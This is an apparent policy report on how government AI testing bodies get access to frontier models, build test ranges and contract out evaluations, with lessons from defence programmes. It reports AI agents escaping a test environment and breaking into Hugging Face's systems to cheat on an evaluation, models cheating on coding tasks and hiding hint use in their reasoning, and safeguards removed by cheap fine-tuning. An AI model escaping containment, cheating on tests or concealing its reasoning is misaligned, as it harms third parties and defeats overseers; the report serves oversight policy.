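The Pentagon's F-35 fighter programme shows the risk of making an important test depend on an unfinished facility. Test pilots had to show that the aircraft could survive against modern air defences and large numbers of enemy fighters. No outdoor range could reproduce those threats, so the plan included 64 trials in a simulator. In 2015 the programme dropped a simulator that Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, was developing and turned to a government-led one, the Joint Simulation Environment.

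The Pentagon began formal operational testing of the F-35 in December 2018 and hoped to decide on full-rate production a year later, according to Navy Times (2023). That decision is supposed to follow proof that an aircraft performs well and is reliable. But in August 2020, eight months after the target date, the programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and that testers could not use it until engineers had fixed it, the US Government Accountability Office reported. The Pentagon blamed the difficulty of integrating the aircraft with the simulator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

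The problem was serious enough that the programme asked three American universities to examine the simulator. Their preliminary view was that the project was feasible, according to Defense Daily's *Lack of F-35 Full-Rate Production Decision*. By 2022 the production decision was more than ten years behind the original plan, and GAO attributed the delay largely to the simulator. Pilots completed the 64 trials in September 2023, which cleared the programme to seek approval, according to Trimble's *F-35 Program Finishes Long-Delayed Simulated Mission Trials*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years after its 2019 target.

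The Pentagon kept buying F-35s even though the tests were missing. GAO found that in 2022 it planned to acquire up to 152 a year despite the delayed decision on full-rate production, and Flying's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says* described this as close to the full rate. Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that Congress could not properly oversee the decision because the final test report was highly classified.

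A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the delay, because the F-35 is the most expensive weapons programme in history. The engineers' hardest task was reproducing the aircraft accurately enough for the results to count. AISI doesn't have to reproduce the model it tests, because a model is software and testers can put the real one into a simulated network. They still have to build the network correctly. Constantin reports that Zero Energy contained a misconfiguration, and an error like that can make an attack easier than the testers intended.

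AI testers have much less time than the Pentagon did, so a testing body has to start building its next range while no model can yet complete the current one. It also has to test the new range on older models before a release depends on it.

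## Access to the companies' models

Testers need to be able to run a new model on a cyber range for the range to be useful. This depends on the company that built the model, and in 2026 it also came to depend on the White House. Access can range from an ordinary customer account to a full copy of the weights, and testers with only an account may miss much of what they could find with the weights.

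### Levels of access

| Level | What testers can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer or attacker can get from the model | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Early interface | The same, while the company can still fix problems | Changes between the tested version and the released one |
| Safeguards-off version | The model's underlying abilities | How well the safeguards would stop an attacker |
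| Visible reasoning | Why the model passed, failed or cheated | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts don't bring out | How the model arrives at its answers |
| Weights | The model's internal workings | How the company trained it, and on what data |
| Internal models | What the strongest systems can do before anyone buys them | Depends on which of the levels above the company allows |

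A customer account is good enough for attacking a model's safeguards, because real attackers have one too. But it is a poor way to measure the model's abilities, since a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. An early interface lets evaluators test a model before release, though the version they get may be weaker than the final product. Companies often keep training a model or adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch.

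Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure how dangerous it is, and a version with safeguards to measure how well they work. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given British and American testers several configurations, from completely unprotected to fully guarded. It also showed them live scores from its classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous requests. Testers could see from the scores how close each attack had come to succeeding, which helped them improve the next one.

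Many models reason in text before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor caught about 95% of one kind of cheating on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning, compared with about 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The text isn't always complete, though. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that Anthropic researchers had slipped into questions that year, its reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

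Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. It can bring out hidden abilities that prompting alone may not. It also shows how easily a customer could remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

Testers who have a model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt will push it towards compliance. They can also search its internal activity for signs that it detects a test. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that audits need this kind of access, along with documents about how the company built the model. Holding the weights also prevents the company from quietly changing the version during a test.

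Testers can't evaluate a model they don't know exists. Companies use some of their strongest models internally for months, and may never sell them. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### Days, secrecy and publication

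Even deep access to a model is of little use if evaluators have only a few days to test it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4, an older model, told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months.

Confidentiality terms limit who can use a test's results. If an agreement bars testers from telling the officials who protect power stations what a model can do, the test does little to help protect those stations. The US centre's agreements avoid part of this problem by allowing "evaluators from across government" to take part.

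The right to publish matters most when a finding is unwelcome. A company has good reason to check a report for trade secrets and for instructions that would help an attacker, but if it could also veto the conclusions, the public would hear only what the company accepted. Governments can be just as restrictive. In June, the US administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments. Transformer notes that the company documents crediting AISI with finding weaknesses list none from the US centre. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing or whether nobody reported what it found.

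### The voluntary route in the United States

The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Neither the government nor the companies published the full texts. In the announcement, NIST said the centre would receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" and would work with the companies on research.

The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST gave more detail this time, saying that developers "frequently" supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards" and that the agreements support testing on classified systems. The centre had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the older agreements as "ongoing".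 The announcement did not specify how many days of access the centre gets, whether a company must offer every model, or who decides what to publish.

Within a week the Commerce Department had taken its announcement offline. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. The department gave no explanation. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since two people familiar with the centre later told Transformer that its testing was continuing. But companies and members of Congress now had even less information about what the government had agreed.

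On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a separate way for the government to access the same models. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The 30 days therefore end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

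The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure" conditions, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

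The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of this route, rather than the US centre. They must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered. The US government may therefore gain more access to models without the centre gaining any.

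Officials finished the detailed framework by early August. It is voluntary and covers only hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it provides no new way to test for biological dangers. It also applies only to closed models (*Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, TechCentral.ie, 2026), which leaves out American open-weight models.

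The terms are still secret. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement in the case. It is hard to see how disclosing the number of days or the rules on publication would help attackers, though some other details would.

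### AISI's agreements

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let AISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind had given it some access.

The arrangements later became deeper and more formal. The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both cover security and the use of AI in public services and the economy, and both are statements of intent, not enforceable contracts. In December 2025 Google DeepMind and AISI announced a memorandum on safety research. The company promised to share its proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two planned joint publications on subjects including how to monitor a model's reasoning.

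That agreement is useful for in-depth research, because outside researchers can seldom study a closed model's full reasoning. But its promise to share models for research doesn't commit Google DeepMind to provide each new model a fixed number of days before launch. AISI's pre-release tests depend on habit and goodwill, which for about two years were enough to get it most of the important models.

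### When Washington wanted to go first

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model, only to a set of US organisations. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

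The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

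The request fits the June order, which gives the government access first and trusted partners second, and lets officials help choose the partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The request also carried pressure. Earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company knew what could follow a refusal.

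On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper said Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

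| Model | Release in September | AISI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it that week |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | First week, to US organisations only | No access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | The request reportedly covered them |

AISI's only confirmed loss is therefore access to Mythos 5.1, for between five and six weeks. Whether it received the model after the reversal is not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names the three models of 22 September, but AISI could test those as an ordinary customer once they were on sale. It may have lost the chance to find problems in them before launch, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 as a customer because the model never went on general sale.

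The Astra test is hard to reconcile with a policy covering "every new frontier model". The US agencies may already have finished with it, or officials may have applied the policy less consistently than the quotation suggests.

The episode is unusually clear evidence that lack of access alone can prevent testing. AISI had the same staff, budget and computers in September as in August, but it could not test the most powerful model of one of its main partners. Hiring more people would not have helped. The episode lasted only weeks, so it isn't evidence of what a long loss of access would do to AISI's output.

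Even a milder version of the policy would leave AISI less time to test. If a company finishes a model 35 days before release and US agencies use their full 30 days first, AISI has 5 days left, but just running the tests could take three weeks. If the two governments test at the same time, AISI has all 35 days and the United States loses only its head start. The head start has some value, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever gets it first. But Britain is a close intelligence ally, and AISI's reports help fix weaknesses in models that Americans use.

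### The European Union's legal powers

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that don't depend on the companies' goodwill. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, using "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (an API is the interface that software uses to reach a model). If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can use Article 93 to require changes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that ignores any of these demands up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

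The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Companies whose models carry systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing their models and reporting serious incidents. Mätzler, who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He saw them as the end of a very cooperative period.

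The Commission had not announced a demand for access to any model by early December. Its AI Office has to read companies' answers to its questions before it can evaluate a model for compliance, so the lack of a demand doesn't show timidity. The Office could move faster if it suspected a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel.

The power has limits even if the Commission uses it boldly. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and a company could launch in the United States months before it launches in Europe. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. Finally, the Commission must consult the board of member states before it evaluates a model, which takes too long for a test before release.

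The threat of demanding a model's weights may get the Office more than actually demanding them would. A provider that knows the Office can demand the weights has a reason to voluntarily offer a good interface and a version of the model with safeguards off. But the threat works only if the provider believes the Office could use the weights, and it may doubt that a unit of about 40 people with no known secure machine of its own could do so.

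### The break-in at Hugging Face

Voluntary and legal access both centre on a model's release. In July 2026, several agents running on two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a secure test environment at the company. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Stan called it the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems.

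A test before release could have warned OpenAI that its models were good at hacking, but it would not have shown that the company's own test environment was too weak to contain them. Outside testers had probably examined Sol's generation already, since OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 lists weaknesses that AISI found. Those testers were looking at what customers might do with the model, while this danger arose during ordinary work inside the company.

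Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan on 4 September what rules existed for reporting such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Both governments have since taken steps on reporting. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The British plan, as Butcher describes it, would tighten reporting rules for companies that run critical national infrastructure. It would not cover a break-in at a firm like Hugging Face unless the law counted the firm as infrastructure.

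Because reports arrive after the damage, a testing body that wants to catch the problem earlier would need access to internal models from the time a company starts running them as agents. It would also need permission to inspect the company's containment. Some current proposals would place government evaluators inside the companies to do this. Without such access, a body could test every model before release and still miss the months when only the company was using it.

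### What the Pentagon didn't buy with the F-35

The F-35 shows the risk of a government leaving the terms of access until later. Anyone who maintains a fighter needs technical data, such as drawings, specifications and repair instructions. They also need data rights, meaning permission to use that material and pass it to another repairer. Under US defence rules, the government can generally do as it likes with data from work it funded entirely, but gets only limited rights to data from work a company funded itself. Even when the government has the rights it needs, the contract must also require the company to deliver the data.

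When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 in 2001, it favoured making the manufacturer responsible for the aircraft throughout its life. Buying a full set of data seemed unnecessary if Lockheed was going to do the work. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that this approach created a "perpetual monopoly" and called it "acquisition malpractice".

In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already found that the programme had no long-term plan for intellectual property. It recommended that the Pentagon work out which rights it owned, what else it needed and what that would cost. Nine years later GAO reported that the Pentagon had still not settled which technical data it needed to take over more of the maintenance. Mechanics in military units lacked data and training for some repairs, more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, and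 only about 55% of the aircraft were fit to fly a mission at any given time. Missing data was just one cause of these problems, along with delays in setting up repair depots and a shortage of spare parts.

Congress has told the Pentagon to move responsibility for maintaining the F-35 to the military services by October 2027. To do that work, the services need data from Lockheed, which has little reason to sell it cheaply. Before Lockheed won the contract in 2001, it was competing with Boeing, and the Pentagon could have made the data a condition of winning. Afterwards the Pentagon had only one supplier, and selling the data would have helped Lockheed's rivals compete for the maintenance work. That work is worth a great deal. GAO estimated that operating and support costs make up about $1.3 trillion of the programme's $1.7 trillion total.

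A company may also refuse to sell at any price. GAO reported in 2006 that the Army had tried to buy the technical data for its Stryker armoured vehicle after the original contract, but the manufacturer declined to sell. Kendall said the Air Force would secure from the start the intellectual property it needed for its next fighter.

AI testers are in a weaker position than the Pentagon was in 2001. Private investors paid for the models, so even the defence rules would give a government few rights to them. AISI also lacks a buyer's leverage, although a government that buys AI services could make test access a condition of its contracts.

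A missed opportunity does less lasting harm in AI, however, because a better agreement can cover the next model a few months later. The most useful terms to settle early are probably the ones neither side needs yet, such as what happens when a company has a dangerous model it doesn't plan to release. A contract would not have preserved AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic can't promise to disobey its own government. Protecting that access would require an agreement between the two states.

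The EU has the opposite problem to the Pentagon's. It secured a legal right of access early and now has to build the means to receive what it can demand.

### The companies' objections

Companies worry most about theft. A model's weights can fit on a few disks, and each extra copy gives spies another target. Testers' records aren't perfect either, and AISI was one of the organisations that reported agents acting outside their instructions this summer. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has pointed out that the companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. That weakens any claim that the weights are safe only with their makers, but it doesn't justify making a second copy in a less secure place.

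The objection applies mainly to the weights. These stay on the company's servers whether testers get early access through an interface or use a version without safeguards over a secure connection. The main risk is then that someone steals the testers' login and uses the version without safeguards. A company can limit this risk by restricting accounts and monitoring for unusual use. Testers who need the weights could work on the company's premises.

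Trade secrets are harder to contain because testers remember what they have seen. Many testers came from one AI company and may later join another, and a tester who sees a rival's unreleased model learns what is possible and roughly when it will appear. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), advised developers to weigh the risks to intellectual property and competition before joining the US framework. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison, and the AI Act binds EU officials to confidentiality. Neither rule stops a former tester from using what they saw to choose a research direction, so companies have a fair case for limiting how many people see an unreleased model and for keeping the training details from most of them.

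Ropes & Gray also warned that a voluntary framework could become something regulators expect. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 suggests that this has partly happened already. This gives companies more reason to seek clear published terms than to stay out of the framework, because an unwritten expectation sets no deadline that they can hold the government to.

Delays from testing cost the companies money, especially when a rival is about to launch. A fixed testing period helps limit the delay, and so does starting the tests on an earlier version while the company finishes the model. Testers would then need only a few days with the final version to check that nothing important had changed.

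A body that can't get a model's weights can still ask to see the model's full reasoning and to fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Together these would reveal much of what the weights would, including some hidden abilities, without creating another copy that could be stolen. The company would have to set up the service and accept that testers will use it to remove the model's safeguards, which some paying customers may already be able to do.

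## Contracting out evaluations and sharing them between countries

A testing body that can't hire enough specialists can pay an outside organisation to do some of the work, or use work that another country's body has already done. AISI, the US centre and the AI Office all do both. Their suppliers write test questions, build cyber ranges and sometimes run the tests.

### What outside suppliers do now

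On 28 October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for models) that it developed with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected DualChem's 600 questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests.

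Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. A typical model got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models often identified a question as having a dangerous use but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied most of the capacity to build the test. The two work under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. US law lets an agency contribute staff and facilities, but not money, to such agreements, so DualChem used some of the centre's staff time but none of its grant budget.

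Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presented the agreement as a way for the government to create benchmarks while independent organisations did the testing. Four months later, Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. The centre can still use Scale's questions, but would be wise to run them on Meta's models itself.

The AI Office pays its suppliers. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission split the work into six lots, averaging €1.5 million each, that cover risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the notice, as copied in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, suppliers must hold workshops with the Office to produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and build new evaluation tools that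 only the Commission can use.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), a member of the same consortium, announced its part in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US centre for similar work. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks, which depend on how people and institutions use a model, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

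These contracts cover judgement as well as routine labour, because suppliers who help set the threshold between an acceptable result and an alarming one also help decide what the Office will treat as dangerous.

AISI seems to buy narrower pieces of work. In July 2025 it awarded a contract for a research partner on hacking and autonomy after receiving 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. It has also worked with the security companies Irregular and SpecterOps on its hacking tests.

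AISI also gives grants through the Alignment Project, which it runs with outside partners. AISI reported that by February 2026 the programme had £27 million in total funding and had chosen its first 60 projects. The grants pay for research on making models behave as intended, which may improve future tests but doesn't help AISI finish testing a model due for release next month.

Companies hire private evaluators too. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for external evaluators to get free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as a qualified and independent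 evaluator. An evaluator's independence is hard to guarantee when the company chooses it, pays it and can hire a different one next time.

### Two proposals for paying auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would choose AI developers' auditors for them. Congress would create it, and the government would oversee it. Developers that opted in would pay a fee, which the clearinghouse would use to support accredited private auditors. Because the clearinghouse would assign the audits, an auditor could no longer win repeat business by going easy on a client.

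An experiment on pollution audits supports the idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to random assignment alone. The repeat measurements also required people who could measure pollution themselves.

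The clearinghouse's weak point is its opt-in fee, which lets a developer that expects a bad result stay out unless customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to join. The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse too, so political pressure could still affect it through accreditation decisions.

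The draft Great American AI Act would move the US centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the centre would license private organisations to audit models. Transformer reports that frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Companies would presumably pay their auditors directly, as they pay their accountants. Auditors would then have a financial reason to please their clients, and the threat of losing their licences would have to outweigh it.

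An audit that a company can ignore may still be useful. Companies already fix weaknesses that AISI finds, although AISI can't order them to. But outsiders could put pressure on a company only if they knew what its auditor had recommended, so the publication rules would matter a great deal. The draft is unlikely to become law soon in any case, because its sponsors have not introduced it and a provision overriding state laws has lost it the support of most Democrats.

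| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| DualChem | The US centre and Scale, by agreement | Each covers its own costs |
| AI Office and AISI contracts | The public body | The public body |
| Private evaluator today | The company | Usually the company |
| Clearinghouse proposal | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through a fee |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The company, from licensed auditors | Presumably the company |

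Both proposals would require government supervisors who can tell a good audit from a bad one. At the US centre, licensing auditors would take time from the same few experts who do the testing.

### What countries share

The main forum for sharing is a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release.

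The network has run joint testing exercises. The one AISI described in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, in order to improve testing methods. An exercise like that can show that two teams get different scores from the same model because they set up the test differently, but a minister couldn't use it to judge whether next month's model is dangerous.

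The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, where they discussed problems in testing agents and demonstrated their tools. Their first guide to best practice came out at about the same time, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is meant for private evaluators and gives sensible advice on comparing models. For instance, testers should always score answers the same way, but they may need to prompt models differently to get the best performance from each.

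NAAIMES's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only how to run existing tests that software can mark. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, building new tests and interpreting results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. These omitted parts of an evaluation need the scarcest staff. The network plans to work on agents next.

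Software is easier to share. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use AISI's Inspect. Each new user saves months of engineering, and AISI loses nothing by sharing it.

The test questions are harder to share. Every extra copy could leak, and some questions would help an attacker. At the time of the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for being open about methods but withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. The AI Office has gone further by ordering tools that are private to the Commission. SecureBio can take its general expertise from Washington to Brussels, but it would need permission to reuse a private test there. If two governments rely on the same supplier, they may share its blind spots, so agreement between their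 results is weaker evidence that the results are right.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible joint work of AISI and the AI Office by sensitivity. It says the two could share methods and tools, run joint tests on released models and recognise each other's results. It lists tests that need sensitive information or special model access as work to do separately. One reason is that AISI holds companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator that can fine them. A company might give AISI less information if it expected the findings to reach the AI Office.

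AISI and the US centre went further. According to AISI, they agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and model access, and transfer expert staff. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other". In late 2024 they ran joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

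The agreement didn't protect AISI's access in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to hold back new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request until AISI regained access. A more senior part of either government can overrule an agreement between two institutes to share access.

Governments can share classified findings through older intelligence arrangements. Two days after the Telegraph reported that access was back, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. They will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The first four belong to the ten-member network, but the other six members (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the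 EU) would need other arrangements. Britain and Canada are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which suggests they have not yet settled how these would work.

Sharing therefore saves a small institute most of the cost of software and basic methods, but the institute must still get its own access to unreleased models and have people who can interpret the results.

### Future Combat Systems

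The American armed forces have tried hiring contractors to make up for a shortage of in-house experts. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by 38% between 1989 and 2002, and many of the lost jobs were in acquisition, the work of specifying and buying weapons, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007). The Army then started the most complicated programme in its history.

Future Combat Systems was meant to replace most of the Army's combat equipment with 14 major new systems, including crewed and uncrewed vehicles, connected by a new network. It needed at least 46 critical technologies and an estimated 63 million lines of software. The Army wanted to develop it in about five and a half years, less time than it usually takes to develop a single weapon. Estimates of its total cost ranged from $163 billion to more than $200 billion.

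Army leaders concluded that they had too few people to run several programme offices, and too little expertise in software and networks. In 2003 they hired Boeing as lead systems integrator, a contractor that helps define the programme, manages the other contractors and makes the parts work together. Boeing's side had 28 people for every Army representative on the network team, and about 15 for every one on the crewed vehicles, where the Army knew more. The real imbalance was worse, because the Army's numbers included staff from service contractors.

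The arrangement did not clearly separate Boeing from the people checking its work. Boeing was developing the software that every other system depended on, and it also helped to lead the organisation that tested the prototypes. Some Army testers worried that they could not do enough independent testing while working so closely with Boeing. The Army and Boeing also revised requirements together. When new armour proved less effective than hoped, the Army raised the vehicles' weight limit from 24 tons to 29, so they no longer fitted the intended transport aircraft.

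The $17.5 billion contract covered Boeing's costs and offered a fee of up to 15%. It required Boeing to make its best efforts but not to deliver a working system. GAO calculated that the Army would have paid more than 80% of the costs by the 2011 design review, although most cost growth in weapons programmes usually comes after that point.

The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on it. Some of the work continued in later programmes, according to RAND, a research organisation that the Army asked to study the failure.

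Outsourcing was only one cause. Most of the critical technologies were immature when development began. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that three years later the programme still lacked firm requirements, a realistic cost estimate and enough assured funding. Senior Pentagon officials also let the Army use its own cost estimates in budget requests instead of much higher independent ones. A fully staffed Army office would probably have struggled with the same plan, but it would have been better able to notice that the plan was unrealistic.

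### Deepwater

The Coast Guard gave away even more control over Deepwater, a 25-year, $24 billion programme to replace or modernise its ships and aircraft. In June 2002 it hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to manage the programme as well as supply the equipment. The Coast Guard said its own acquisition staff lacked the training and experience for a project of that size.

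In *Deepwater*, Skinner (2007), the inspector general (internal auditor) of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the contractor had full technical authority over designs. The Coast Guard was only an expert "advisor", and the contractor could ignore its advice. The Coast Guard had helped write 1,175 design standards for its new ships, but after hearing from the competing bidders it turned 85% of them into guidance. The winning bidder could then choose alternative standards and certify its own compliance.

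In December 2002 the Coast Guard's engineers warned that the structure of the largest new ship, the National Security Cutter, was too weak. Managers still authorised production in June 2004 and extended the contractor's deal in May 2006. Skinner later found that the hull would not last the required 30 years in rough seas. The first two ships were expected to cost $775 million, not including structural repairs and a further $302 million that the contractor was claiming.

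The programme also lengthened old patrol boats to 123 feet, but the Coast Guard took them out of service in November 2006 because of performance problems. A planned drone was more than a year late after the Coast Guard had committed $113.6 million to it.

Other parts of the programme went better. GAO's *Coast Guard* found that 7 of the 10 classes of ships and aircraft were on or ahead of schedule. New engines made one helicopter much safer, but the work finished late, and Skinner thought the Coast Guard's own repair centre could have done it faster and more cheaply. Coast Guard officials disagreed. Skinner also blamed vague requirements and a tendency to put speed first, which could have damaged the programme under any manager.

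In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over the lead role and open future work to competition, according to GAO. Its reform plan included rebuilding its acquisition workforce and taking back technical authority.

The two programmes failed in somewhat different ways. The Army had too few people who understood the network. The Coast Guard had engineers who understood the hull and found the flaw 18 months before production began, but nobody had to act on their finding.

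### How much skill a body has to keep

An AI testing body that buys evaluations needs staff skilled enough to specify and judge the work, and the right to reject inadequate work. To specify an evaluation, the staff have to decide which attacker they are worried about, what help from a model would matter, and which result would change a decision. A supplier can advise on all of this, but it has an interest in recommending the kind of test it sells.

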